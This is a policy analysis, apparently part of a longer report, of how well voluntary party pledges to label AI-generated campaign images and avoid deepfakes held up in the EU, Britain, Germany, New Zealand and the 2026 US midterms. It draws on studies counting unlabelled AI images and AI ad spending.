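The code commits the European parties "and any member parties signing up to it". International IDEA lists seven national parties that signed, three from Finland and one each from Denmark, Germany, Ireland and Sweden. The list does not include Lega, AfD, Rassemblement National, Reconquête or the other French parties in the AI Forensics count.

None of the 19 Italian or 51 French posts therefore broke a promise that their publisher had made. Some of the French posts also belonged to the legislative campaign, which the code did not cover. Nazari and De Sessa state that the code did not apply to Lega and use the posts to argue for mandatory rules. Other accounts are less careful. DFRLab asks whether Lega and Rassemblement National will face consequences for "violating" the code, and Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón refer to the far-right parties' "explicit commitments"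 to label AI content.

ID still had some responsibility for its members, because under clause 10 it was supposed to encourage them to sign the code or at least observe it. Lega and Rassemblement National did neither, though ID may have asked them to. ID was also less separate from its members in practice than it was formally. DFRLab found that its French website shared an IP address with Rassemblement National's.

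The charge against ID itself is stronger, but DFRLab overstates it too. It writes that "nearly all" of ID's AI posts violated the code, but ID signed the code on 9 April 2024 and, by DFRLab's own account, had used such images since autumn 2023. Posts from before the signing could not have violated the code. One of DFRLab's main examples, a video with nine AI images, first appeared in October 2023. Another is a set of posters urging members of the European Parliament not to vote for the EU's migration pact. Parliament voted on the pact on 10 April, so ID had probably published most or all of these posters before it signed.

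Clause 9 closes part of this gap by requiring a party to remove "any content" placed on its behalf that violates the code, with no exception for older posts. ID very likely broke this clause by leaving dozens of unlabelled images online. Adding labels would have been enough to comply. It is unclear how many new unlabelled images ID published between 9 April and the vote, because DFRLab gives no separate count.

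### What compliance cost

Nine of the ten signatories attracted no comparable criticism, but this is weak evidence that the code restrained them, because most parties made little use of AI images in 2024. In the French study, 33 of the 38 parties and coalitions published none that the researchers could confirm, and no French party had signed the code.

The parties also reported little change. When the Commission surveyed them after the election, only a few mentioned restraint in using AI. One Finnish party had refrained from AI content, the European Free Alliance had labelled its own, and the European Green Party had shared guidelines on AI and social media. Most national parties gave no details. The European Free Alliance's labels are the best evidence that the code influenced a signatory, though the party may have planned to label its images anyway.

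ID had been using unlabelled AI images for months, so complying with the code would have required a real change, which ID seems not to have made. The parties that kept the code had to change little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it, and by that measure the code was deep only for ID.

Later events in France also suggest that habit explains much of the restraint. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) repeated the study for the municipal elections of March 2026. It found that generative AI had become a normal campaign tool that was increasingly replacing material made by people, and that most of the parties' AI content was still unlabelled. Macron's party Renaissance had published no confirmed AI images in the 2024 study, although it had signed nothing. By 2026, when the tools were better and more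 familiar, it was one of the two most prominent users, along with Reconquête.

The code also applied to European parties, which compete little with each other for votes. Voters cannot choose between ID and the European People's Party on a ballot, so neither federation gains much by using a fake or loses much by abstaining. National parties such as Rassemblement National and Renaissance were competing for votes and would have lost more by giving up fakes, but the code did not apply to them unless they signed it separately.

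It is uncertain whether national parties gained anything from the images, and Euronews (2024) reported that the effect on voters was difficult to assess. Salvini's picture of the pregnant man drew 612,000 views on X, but the most-viewed post there in the "L'Europe sans eux" campaign drew little more than 7,000. Rassemblement National won the European election in France by a wide margin, so seven posts are unlikely to have decided the result. Parties also win European Parliament seats roughly in proportion to their votes, so few of them faced a tied race that a small advantage could decide.

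### Consequences and the promised review

Nobody appears to have punished ID or any of its members under the code. In response to Lega's posts, Nazari and De Sessa could suggest only alerting the politicians who had negotiated the code, telling Jourová's office, or going to the press.

In October 2024, ANSA's *EP poll not deepfake armageddon some media predicted* (2024) covered a study which concluded that voluntary agreements by parties and platforms "have not prevented the sharing of political deepfakes". That standard is demanding, because outsiders could have shared deepfakes even if every signatory had kept the code. The study also cited DFRLab's finding that ID had violated the code.

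The European Commission credits six European parties with good practices that include post-election reviews and discussions with other parties: the European People's Party, the Party of European Socialists, the Greens, the European Conservatives and Reformists, the European Democratic Party and the European Free Alliance. ID is not among them. The Commission lists the practices together, so it is unclear which of the six held a review, and it cites no joint review published by all ten signatories. Its main source is a note by International IDEA on survey responses, so the practices are self-reported.

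The European Commission's own assessment, published in June 2025, is mild. The main report calls the signing "a positive step forward", finds "differing levels of adherence" and asks national parties for more commitment. The longer staff document acknowledges that some unwatermarked AI images went against the code, but neither document announces any consequences.

The Commission also gives the most widely quoted total, at least 131 instances of undeclared AI content, based on work by DFRLab, Alliance4Europe and AI Forensics. This is not a count of breaches. If it includes all 70 posts found by Alliance4Europe and AI Forensics, more than half came from parties that had not signed the code. Some posts may also be counted twice, because both DFRLab and Alliance4Europe examined Salvini's account.

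The Commission found that highly manipulative deepfakes were not prominent, with limited exceptions. In the weeks before the vote, about 4% of the disinformation that a European network of fact-checkers examined contained AI content, slightly less than the 5% of previous months. This figure covers disinformation from every source, including foreign governments and anonymous accounts, so it does not show that the code had an effect.

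### From a promise to a legal duty

The EU was already preparing a law on labelling when the parties signed the code. The AI Act requires companies to make their systems' synthetic output machine-detectable, for example with a watermark. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that they used AI. The act entered into force in August 2024, but these duties were not due to start until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving companies more time to add machine-readable marks to the output of existing generators, but it did not propose delaying the duty to disclose deepfakes.

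Unlike the code, the duty to disclose covers national parties whether or not they agree to it, so Lega and Rassemblement National cannot avoid it by leaving their federation to sign. Breaching the transparency rules can also lead to fines of up to €15 million, or more for large companies.

In other respects the law requires less than clause 3b. The law's definition of a deepfake covers content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic picture of Macron in uniform would need a notice, but a cartoon of a pregnant man probably would not. The picture of the *Divine Comedy* burning is harder to classify because it looks like a news photograph but shows no known person or real event. The law allows a lighter disclosure for evident satire, so that the notice doesn't spoil the work.

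The act also applies to unpaid posts. This has become more important since Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU.

Enforcement will depend partly on whether authorities can prove that a party used AI. In 2024, researchers had to look for distorted hands and compare the results of unreliable detectors, and Romano and colleagues excluded images they suspected but could not confirm. By the French municipal elections of 2026, AI Forensics found unlabelled party images that still carried watermarks such as Google's SynthID. When a watermark survives, it is much better evidence of AI use than visual flaws or detector results.

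## Party promises in Britain, Germany and New Zealand

Only seven national parties signed the European code. In Britain, campaigners wrote a code and asked the national parties to sign it. German parties negotiated their own code without the party that used AI images most. New Zealand's parties each chose their own terms and told a broadcaster how they would and would not use AI.

### Britain: a code in search of signatories

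In April 2024 Demos, a British think tank, published an open letter asking the country's political parties to adopt a code of practice on generative AI. Those who signed the letter included the fact-checking charity Full Fact, the British Computer Society, the consumer champion Martin Lewis and Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2024), which also signed. The code asked each party for four commitments:

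1. Not to use generative AI to make materially misleading content, meaning content that could convince people something is real when it is not.
2. To label any non-trivial use of generative AI clearly, including in satire, where people are likely to notice the label.
3. Not to amplify misleading synthetic content, including content from third parties, and to call it out when the risk is significant.
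4. To give staff, members, campaigners and supporters clear guidelines on AI, and to publish them.

The third commitment could have required parties to give up the most. Suppose an anonymous account posts a fake recording of the opposition leader three days before the vote. A governing party that had nothing to do with it has kept the first commitment, but could still gain by sharing the clip and asking whether it is genuine. Under the code, the party may not do this, and in a serious case it is expected to defend its rival.

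The fourth commitment is the easiest for outsiders to check, because a party has either published guidelines or not. None of the four commitments sets a penalty or names anyone to hear complaints.

(Labelling is easy when no rival is involved. Darren Hughes of the Electoral Reform Society, another signatory of the letter, illustrated the Electoral Reform Society's *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference* with an AI picture of a robot at a computer, and the caption says that AI made it.)

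Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May, with the vote only six weeks away. The next day the Minderoo Centre repeated the call for the major parties to sign, so evidently not all of them had. Labour had led the national polls by a wide margin for more than a year. A fake gains a party little in a lopsided race, so the two main parties should have given up fairly little by signing, though many individual seats were close.

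Until its main rivals sign, a party that adopts such a code limits only itself.

### Germany: an agreement among six parties

German parties made their agreement in December 2024, two months before the federal election of 23 February 2025. The text, the SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024), covers much more than AI. The parties also promised not to damage each other's posters, make personal attacks, or target ads by religion or sexual identity.

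Two clauses deal with AI. In one, the parties promised to label AI-generated images, video and audio with the words "KI-generierter Inhalt" ("AI-generated content"). The label had to be unmistakable, impossible to overlook and inseparable from the content. A note in the caption or a platform label behind a menu would not meet this requirement, because people can share a picture without either.

In the other clause, the parties promised not to use deepfakes to make a competitor appear to say something they had not said. This promise is narrower than the European code, which also covered altered appearances. A silent fake video of a rival accepting a bribe would not break the clause, although it would probably break the agreement's separate ban on deliberate falsehoods.

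The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, cites a press report that six parties joined the agreement: the Social Democrats (SPD), the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU), the Greens, the liberal FDP and the Left. The far-right AfD and the new left-wing populist party BSW did not join. The signatories deliberately excluded the AfD, since the agreement also rules out any cooperation with that party.

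They had reason to expect the AfD to use AI. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, studied AI in the German campaigns of 2024, including AfD deepfakes in the European election and the BSW's use of AI in three state elections.

The best evidence of what followed comes from *A new face of political advertising?* (Geise, Luther and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,553 images from the Instagram accounts of the main parties and 315 from those of their youth organisations over the last six weeks of the campaign. Trained coders looked for signs of AI, such as implausible fabric or extra fingers, and checked the picture and accompanying text for a label. They classified 68 images as AI-generated, and none had a label.

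| Account | Unlabelled AI images | In the agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| AfD | 39 | No |
| CSU | 8 | Yes |
| BSW | 3 | No |
| Other parties, including the CDU and the Greens | 3 | Yes |
| Jusos (SPD youth organisation) | 13 | Not as a separate signatory |
| Linksjugend (Left youth organisation) | 2 | Not as a separate signatory |

According to the coders, the signatories posted 11 unlabelled AI images on their own accounts, each of which broke the labelling clause. The coders could have been wrong about some. The researchers ran the suspicious images through two automated detectors, which gave median scores of 0.77 and 0.02 on a scale where 1 means almost certainly AI. They concluded that neither tool was reliable and kept the coders' judgements.

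Like the 2024 French count, this one excludes politicians' own accounts. It also covers only Instagram and only fully AI-generated images, not altered photographs.

The agreement refers to parties and doesn't mention their youth organisations, which leaves another way around the promise. The SPD posted at most one of the 68 images, while its youth organisation, the Jusos, posted 13, including a picture of a girl with a distorted face above a slogan about punctual public transport. That picture wouldn't have deceived anyone, but the labelling clause has no exception for harmless pictures, and the SPD could have asked the Jusos to add the label.

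The parties' managing directors were supposed to resolve suspected breaches among themselves. The agreement provides for no arbitrator, no published decision and no penalty. This weakens even the threat of bad publicity, because the SPD could have complained about the CSU's pictures, received an apology and never told voters. Geise and colleagues told the public about the pictures, but only after the election, when no party could lose votes over them.

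### What one party outside costs the others

We can extend the two-campaign example to show what the six parties gained and risked. Suppose every pair of parties plays that game, and a party's result is the sum of its results against all its rivals. Six parties keep an agreement not to use fakes, and a seventh, outside the agreement, uses them. Each of the six gets 0 against the other five and −3 against the seventh, for a total of −3. The seventh gets +3 against each of the six, for a total of +18.

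If there were no agreement and all seven used fakes, each would get −1 against each of its six rivals, for a total of −6. So the six are better off with the agreement, even though the outsider benefits from it far more than they do.

With fewer signatories, an agreement can leave them worse off than having none. In a three-party race, two signatories would each score −3 by keeping their agreement, but −2 if all three parties used fakes. An agreement with one party outside breaks even at three signatories, and one with two parties outside needs more than five to benefit them. If the BSW had used fakes as freely as the AfD, the six signatories would each have scored −6, barely better than the −7 they would have scored if every party had done so.

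A signatory could improve its result from −3 to −1 by answering the outsider in kind. But it can't aim an unlabelled picture on Instagram at one rival alone. The picture also competes with posts from the other five signatories, who have kept their promise and now have a reason to break it. The German deepfake clause made a reply harder still, because it protects all political competitors, including politicians from the AfD, which had not made the promise itself.

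The parties could have chosen a conditional pledge, which binds only while rivals keep the same promise. If the condition had covered the AfD, the pledge would have lapsed almost at once, since AI images made up about half of the AfD's posts throughout the six weeks. An unconditional promise was probably the only kind that could last, and it could do so because the parties gave up little by keeping it.

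Keeping the pledge put a party at little disadvantage because most of the AfD's images were not fakes of its rivals. Of the 68 AI images from all accounts, 32 were symbolic scenes, 26 showed invented citizens, and only four were portraits of a politician. A party that gave up such pictures could use stock photographs or pay an illustrator, so the −3 in the example is much too large a loss for this campaign.

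A few AfD images came closer to a real attack. One showed two versions of Friedrich Merz, the CDU's candidate for chancellor, interacting with each other, and its text alleged that the CDU was financing "the terror" against itself. If the AfD had signed, it would have had to label the image, but even this image would not have broken the deepfake clause, because it did not attribute any statement to Merz.

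There is little sign that the signatories responded with fakes of their own. The CSU is a possible exception. It competes with the AfD for conservative voters in Bavaria, and its AI posts were mainly about the economy and internal security, which were also prominent themes in the AfD's. The CSU may have been matching a rival outside the agreement, but eight images are too few to tell, and its designers may simply have found AI convenient.

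### New Zealand: six parties, six sets of terms

The parties in New Zealand's election on 7 November 2026 had no joint agreement on AI. In February, the six main parties described their positions to 1News for *What parties say about the threat of AI to fool voters* (2026). National, ACT and New Zealand First were in government, and Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori were in opposition.

| Party | Own AI images or video | Labels and fakes |
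|---|---|---|
| National | May appear on social media | "Strives" to mark them, does not condone misleading depictions of real people |
| ACT | Yes, to supplement stock photos | "As a rule" no false images of real people, expects disclosure where material could mislead |
| New Zealand First | Yes, for memes and other visuals | Public label on anything made with AI, no misleading deepfakes |
| Labour | None | Wants all parties to disclose AI images and video |
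| Greens | None planned | Wants parties to be transparent, but finds it hard to disclose every use |
| Te Pāti Māori | Not ruled out | Use must be disclosed and respect tikanga (Māori custom) |

In New Zealand, unlike in Germany, all the main rivals had made some kind of promise. But each party wrote its own, and the parties with the most use for AI images wrote the loosest ones. National promised only to "strive" to mark its content. ACT's rule against fakes of real people allowed exceptions. New Zealand First made the firmest promise of the three, saying it would label anything it created with AI.

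Labour and the Greens probably gave up little. During the 2023 campaign, Labour's campaign manager had already said that the party had not used AI images and did not intend to, according to Newshub's *National uses realistic-looking AI-generated health workers, scared woman to front attack ads* (2023). The Greens' restraint came more from their ethical, privacy and environmental objections to generative AI than from any promise. They said they would encourage staff to avoid AI tools, but admitted they could not guarantee a campaign entirely free of them.

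National also continued a practice from 2023, when it confirmed that the nurses, robbers and crime victim in its attack ads were AI-generated. 1News' *Revealed* (2023) reported that National's leader, Christopher Luxon, saw little difference between prompting an image generator and buying a stock photo of actors. Journalists could also find images that National had not used, because Midjourney kept a public log of what its users made. For 2026, National added a promise to mark such content.

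A party also has to know that an image is AI-generated before it can label it. In April 2025 ACT published a post about mortgage savings with a stock picture of a smiling couple. Todd Stephenson, the MP who authorised the post, said the party was not completely aware that the image was AI-generated. *The implications of the ACT Party using AI in social media content* (McKoy and Singh, 2025) reports that the image's title on the stock site was "happy Māori couple sitting in a cozy living room, generated ai". The party seems to have been careless rather than deceitful, and could have avoided the mistake by reading the title.

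### National's promise in practice

National used AI against its rivals at about the time it described its policy to 1News. On 9 February it posted AI-generated images on Facebook, according to a request reproduced in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Official Information Act request relating to AI images used in National Party* (2026). Requests from that week describe caricatures of Labour, Green and Te Pāti Māori politicians, and a caption that said National had asked AI to show what it knew about those parties.

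The cartoons carried a caption identifying them as AI-made, and readers were unlikely to mistake caricatures for photographs, so National kept its promise. Lensen and Geddis (2026), in *AI is already creeping into election campaigns. NZ’s rules aren’t ready*, still count the cartoons among the more concerning uses of AI, because the tools let almost anybody produce at virtually no cost what once required a professional illustrator.

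A member of the public asked the department how National had made and approved the images, requesting the prompts, the approval process, internal discussions and any party policy on AI. The DPMC's *Official Information Act request relating to AI image guidelines and use* (2026) records that the department refused because it did not hold the information and New Zealand's freedom-of-information law does not apply to the National Party. Outsiders could therefore see the posts but could not tell whether the party had any procedure for doing what it said it would "strive" to do. Published guidelines, which the fourth British commitment calls for, would have answered part of the request.

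A harder case came in the middle of the year, when National posted a 41-second Facebook video attacking the Greens' tax plan. The voiceover said that anyone who wanted to earn $160,000 would have to pay 45% of it in tax, which taken literally meant $72,000. The Greens proposed that rate only for income above $160,000. Their plan left the first $10,000 untaxed and charged at most 33.5% on the rest up to that level, so a person earning exactly $160,000 would have paid less than $50,250.

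Journalists found Google's SynthID watermark in several frames, which suggested that AI had edited parts of the imagery, according to 1News' *National's attack post spreading 'misinformation', Greens say* (2026). People who watched in a web browser saw no AI label, but National later pointed out that a flag was visible in Facebook's mobile app.

National can therefore argue that it kept its promise, although voters using a desktop computer saw no notice. Whether it did also depends on who was responsible for the flag. If National declared its use of AI when it uploaded the video, it did at least part of what it had promised. If Facebook added the flag after detecting the watermark, the disclosure came from Facebook instead of National, and only people using the app saw it.

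The Greens replied without AI content of their own, calling the video "AI slop" (Otago Daily Times, *Greens criticise National attack ad as 'AI slop'*, 2026) and accusing National of spreading misinformation. A party that has promised not to use AI loses very little by replying this way, but the reply gave National no strong reason to back down. Finance minister Nicola Willis offered to give the social media team "a bit of a lesson in marginal tax rates" if they needed one. The party leader's office then defended the video as accurate, and it was still online the day after 1News asked about it.

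The misleading part was the voiceover's claim about tax, so even a perfect label disclosing that AI had edited the pictures would not have helped voters much.

### Complaints and rulings

Lensen and Geddis explain that New Zealand law did not require parties to disclose their use of AI and did not generally ban false election ads. Ads had to name the people responsible for them, which made a party's own content easy to trace. ACT had wanted the Electoral Commission and the media to hold people who spread AI misinformation accountable, but the commission told the NZ Herald in 2023 that it did not regulate the content of election ads and had no position on AI in them.

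Complaints about most ads outside television and radio went to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry's own regulator. Several of its decisions in the 2026 campaign concerned National's claims about tax. None was about AI, but they give an idea of what a complaint about a misleading AI ad could have achieved.

The ASA partly upheld one complaint, about a July flyer on Labour's proposed capital gains tax. It told National not to use the flyer again in its current form, according to Dexter (2026), in *Complaint partly upheld against 'misleading' National attack ad*. The ruling came in September, when the flyer had been in letterboxes for weeks. Having to change a leaflet is a very small penalty for a party in a national campaign.

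The ASA rejected other complaints because it treated the claims as opinion. It did not uphold complaints about billboards claiming that a Labour-led coalition would introduce nine new taxes, which it saw as a forward-looking opinion about other parties' policies. It also dismissed a complaint about an ad that Price (2026), a media lawyer, believed to be National's "Triple Your Taxes". In *ASA cops out again*, Price accused the ASA of letting parties "get away with blatantly misleading ads".

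National's campaign chair, Simeon Brown, then announced on social media that the ASA had confirmed the nine taxes. Ricketts (2026), in *National celebrates another ASA win... with a stretch*, points out that the ASA had not confirmed them. A failed complaint can apparently help the advertiser more than the person who complained, so L, the loss from being reported in the worked example, may even be negative.

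New Zealand does have one criminal rule against lies in election ads. In the last three days of the election period, it is an offence to publish a knowingly false statement to influence voters. But voting in 2026 lasted 12 days, so a party could lie on most of them without committing this offence. Lensen and Geddis wanted the rule to cover the whole voting period, and they wanted a new law requiring parties to disclose AI use. Isaacs had already called for a disclosure law in *Playing politics with AI* (2025).

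AI ads were still in the news in October, for example in the Otago Daily Times' *The impact of AI ads on the election campaign* (2026). But New Zealand First's campaign manager, Darroch Ball, had said in February that he worried less about other parties than about ordinary social media users who fake images or recordings of politicians. In mid-October, a fake Labour poster circulated online, promising to make the former prime minister Jacinda Ardern governor-general. A week before overseas voting began, Atkinson reported in *No, Labour hasn't promised to make Jacinda Ardern NZ governor-general* that the party had made no such promise.

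## American campaigns from the failed 2024 guidelines to the 2026 midterms

The best-documented attempt at a party pledge on AI in the United States failed within the party that proposed it. In March 2024 the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's central organisation, sent four pages of draft guidelines to the five committees that work to elect Democrats to the House, the Senate, governorships, state legislatures and state attorney general's offices. The DNC hoped their leaders would join its chair, Jaime Harrison, in a public statement, but the plan "went nowhere", according to the Associated Press' *Democrats wanted an agreement on using artificial intelligence. It went nowhere* (2024).

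### The Democrats' unsigned guidelines

Most of what the draft asked for was ordinary good practice. The committees would have agreed to:

- make no misleading content with generative AI
- flag any images or video that AI had created
- tell people when they were dealing with a bot
- make a real person accountable for approving AI content
- check the tools' work and guard against bias
- use AI to assist staff, not to replace them.

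Democratic operatives, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press why the committees held back. Some senior officials feared that the agreement would place unforeseen limits on how campaigns used AI. Some worried about offending technology executives who donated to the party. Aides to the House and Senate committees also felt rushed because the DNC wanted an answer within a few days.

The party had donors in the AI industry. Since the start of 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI had given over $200,000 to Biden's campaign and its joint fundraising committee, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, had given over $500,000. But no donor is on record as objecting to the draft. OpenAI had signed the tech accord the month before and had banned political campaigning with its tools, so Altman was unlikely to object to a promise not to mislead voters.

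The short deadline could explain a delay of a few weeks, but there was still no agreement in June. I think the main reason was that the committees feared restricting themselves. ABC News' *Nervous about falling behind the GOP* described a party struggling that spring with how to use AI at all, and the draft would have bound only Democrats. The five committees were competing with Republicans, not each other, and the Republican National Committee had already aired an ad with AI images in 2023 and did not answer questions about its own guidelines.

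In the two-campaign example, a side that abstains while its rival uses fakes gets −3. That outcome was still unlikely in 2024, because hardly anybody was paying to run AI ads. The committees were barely using such ads but declined to give them up, in case they wanted them later.

Presidential candidates were no more willing to promise restraint. In 2023 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked them to take an "AI Pledge" to label anything made with generative AI and not to use it to misrepresent a competitor or themselves, or to confuse people about how to vote. None had taken it when Nover wrote about the idea in *I pledge allegiance against AI*. One candidate, Ron DeSantis, had already used an artificial Donald Trump voice in an attack ad.

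Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, endorsed Fowler's pledge but doubted it would be enough. He said that most candidates might sign, but that those who refused would pull everyone down to "a lower common denominator" unless the government set rules.

### How many AI ads there were

The standard count of AI ads comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains the method. Researchers follow up on ads that journalists or the tracking firm AdImpact have identified as using AI, search for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watch for AI visuals while coding other television and online ads. They then add AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor spent to run each ad.

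The October figures below come from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The final figures come from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026).

| Count | AI ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Ads without a disclaimer |
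|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cycle | – | Under $50,000 | – | – |
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | – | – |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 73% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% | – |

(The jump to 90% in the last row may not be real. Republicans already accounted for 88% of the spending in October, and the final figure could be a share of spending too.)

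The dollar amounts are what sponsors paid to show the ads, not what they paid for AI. An ad counts even if AI made only part of it, such as a handshake that would once have come from a stock library, so the $137 million was not all spent on deepfakes. That total was little more than 1% of all spending on campaign ads, which AdImpact put at over $10 billion in October, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

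The researchers warn that they have missed ads, because AI use is often hard to see and no federal rule requires a disclaimer. They can easily find ads with disclaimers by searching for the disclaimers, but they find other AI ads only when the ads look artificial or attract a journalist's attention. The true share of AI ads without a disclaimer was therefore probably higher than 73%, and the most convincing fakes are the most likely to have been missed.

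Disclosure also seems to have become rarer as the vote approached. About 51 of the 164 ads in the September count had a disclaimer, compared with about 59 of the 220 in October. Only eight or nine of the 56 ads added between the two counts had one, or roughly 15%. Researchers may have found some older ads late, so this is weak evidence that campaigns disclosed less under pressure.

In September, ads without a disclaimer also had more money behind them on average. They made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, which works out to around $550,000 per ad, compared with around $350,000 for ads with a disclaimer.

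### The fakes of James Talarico

State representative James Talarico won the Democratic nomination for the US Senate in Texas in March 2026. His Republican opponent was Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general. Talarico became one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and his opponents' ads varied considerably in accuracy.

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign arm for Senate races, started in March with an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico smiles in front of a Texas flag and reads posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier. One was "Radicalised white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country." The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) notes that he never filmed such a video and that the ad included the words "AI-generated".

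In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, released six AI ads mocking Talarico within several days. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) compared them with his record. In one ad he wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" that includes a line about "changing the gender of all your offspring". Talarico had said that same month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another ad shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for men with guns. It omits part of his earlier remark that the border should have a giant welcome mat and "a lock on the door".

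Paxton's own campaign distributed the ad that got the most attention in the autumn. In it, an AI-generated Talarico sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary. By the end, he is drawing himself with a crown, in crayon, on an open Bible. The ad draws on things Talarico had said but puts them in an absurd scene. Dale Leal observed that a notice about AI appears 20 seconds in, after most of the monologue.

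The notices in the NRSC's and Paxton's ads disclosed only that AI had made the footage, which many viewers would have guessed from the crayons. Even a clear AI notice on the border ad would not have revealed that half of the quotation was missing.

Talarico responded without using AI. His spokesman accused Paxton and "special interests in DC" of distorting Talarico's likeness because they could not rely on facts. Talarico pointed out that he had tried to ban AI deepfakes through legislation. He then addressed the fakes in his own advertising. Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes an ad in which Talarico walks through a warehouse full of television sets playing the attacks, denies them one by one, and says he does not need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough." Another of his ads, which attacked Paxton over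 data centres, carried the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI."

This was the closest any prominent candidate in the race came to an AI pledge, but he only described ads he had already made and promised nothing about future ones. Still, after telling Texans that he didn't need AI, he would have looked foolish if a reporter had caught him using it. Restraint had a drawback, since he had to spend airtime saying that he was not a member of the Chinese Communist Party, but it also gave him a line of attack, and candidates have less reason to abandon restraint they can advertise.

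### When the candidate doesn't make the ad

If Paxton had made and kept a pledge not to use deepfakes, Texans would still have seen most of these ads. Outside groups accounted for 82.5% of the more than $112 million spent on ads in the race between 8 and 27 September, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). Paxton spent almost nothing himself, apart from about $800,000 in coordination with his party, so a pledge that bound only him would have covered less than 1% of the spending.

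In June 2026, Minnesota's lieutenant governor, Peggy Flanagan, was seeking the Democratic nomination for US Senate when an outside group, North Star Dawn PAC, ran an attack ad with a manipulated photo of her. No candidate was visibly involved in the ad. Flanagan said the photo was an AI deepfake (Selvig, 2026, *Flanagan criticizes attack ad which claims include an AI deepfake*). She won the nomination anyway and faced the Republican Michele Tafoya in November.

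The group spent $6.2 million against Flanagan in all, according to the ad-tracking site Semblen's *Minnesota Senate 2026 ads* (2026). That was about 70% of the $8.8 million that outside groups reported spending to oppose her, though only some of the group's money can have gone to the ad with the photo.

An attack on Flanagan in June could have helped a Democratic rival as well as Tafoya. Federal law forbids groups like this one to coordinate their ads with a candidate, so an opponent who benefits can truthfully deny having had any say. A pledge could have stopped the ad only if it covered outside groups, as one in Massachusetts did in 2012.

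### Close races

The worked example implies that AI fakes should be most tempting in tied races, and some did appear in such races. *AI Deepfakes Hit Wisconsin's Most Competitive Congressional Race* (van Wagtendonk, 2026) describes an AI video about an "anointed" candidate in a House district that both parties badly wanted to win.

By October, AI ads had also appeared in 34 states, in races large and small. *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* (Higginbotham, 2026) includes examples ranging from a US Senate race in Kansas to a Missouri House race. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, used AI ads in a state that had not elected a Republican governor since 2002.

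It is still unknown whether AI ads clustered in close races more than other ads did. Ads of all kinds cluster there because donors send their money there. Senate races alone took in nearly $500 million of advertising in those three weeks of September, more than a fifth of it in Texas. Even if campaigns had chosen at random which ads to make with AI, most AI ads would have run in competitive states. Answering the question would require AI's share of the ads in each race, but the published Wesleyan totals are national.

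Fakes may cluster less than the example implies. A fake adds only about one percentage point to the chances of a candidate who trails by 12, but an AI video costs so little to make that the gain may be worth it. A candidate who expects to lose also has less of a reputation to protect.

### Who answered in kind

Republicans who ran against other Republicans did answer deepfakes with deepfakes. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* describes the primary in Kentucky's 4th congressional district, where Ed Gallrein challenged the incumbent, Thomas Massie. An ad against Massie showed him checking into a hotel and holding hands with two left-wing Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Ads supporting Massie showed Gallrein abandoning Donald Trump in a foxhole.

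In Georgia's Republican primary for governor, Brad Raffensperger used AI to show his opponents firing guns in the air and fighting with padded sticks. Another candidate, Burt Jones, released an entirely AI-generated ad that showed his runoff opponent shovelling money into a furnace.

Democrats mostly left AI out of their ads and criticised Republicans for using it. By 11 October they had paid for 12% of the ads in the Wesleyan count, or about 26. The Democratic examples that Axios found were also milder. Jasmine Crockett, who lost the Texas Senate primary to Talarico, used AI to make a crowd look bigger, which Fowler's pledge would have ruled out. Harry Dunn, a House candidate in Maryland, briefly showed AI-generated men in suits labelled "Crypto" and "AIPAC" tossing golden basketballs in a fairground game. Neither example attributed a false statement to an opponent.

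Most Democrats evidently didn't see themselves as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply to fakes is more fakes. Several strategists told Shuham that voters' worries about living costs, corporate power and authenticity mattered more than any edge from synthetic video. The National Democratic Training Committee, which trains candidates, launched a course in 2025 that advises against faking opponents, and more than 1,000 people took it. The advertising firm GMMB asked its clients to consider whether obvious AI would undercut an ad's message.

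Democratic committees refused to promise, under the failed 2024 guidelines, that they would make no misleading AI content, and two years later their candidates mostly made none. If the committees had signed, people would now cite 2026 as an impressive case of a pledge kept while the other side broke every rule in it. But the pledge would not have caused the restraint, since the candidates showed the same restraint without one.

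### Why Republicans used AI so much more

Better tools explain the growth since 2024. Video generators improved enormously in two years, and the share of political consultants who used AI at work every week rose from 59% to 83% in one year, according to a survey that Greenwood cites. Both parties had access to the same tools, but Democrats chose to use them behind the scenes rather than on screen. Around 200 campaigns used one progressive group's software to track what chatbots told voters about their candidates, and others had AI draft their fundraising emails.

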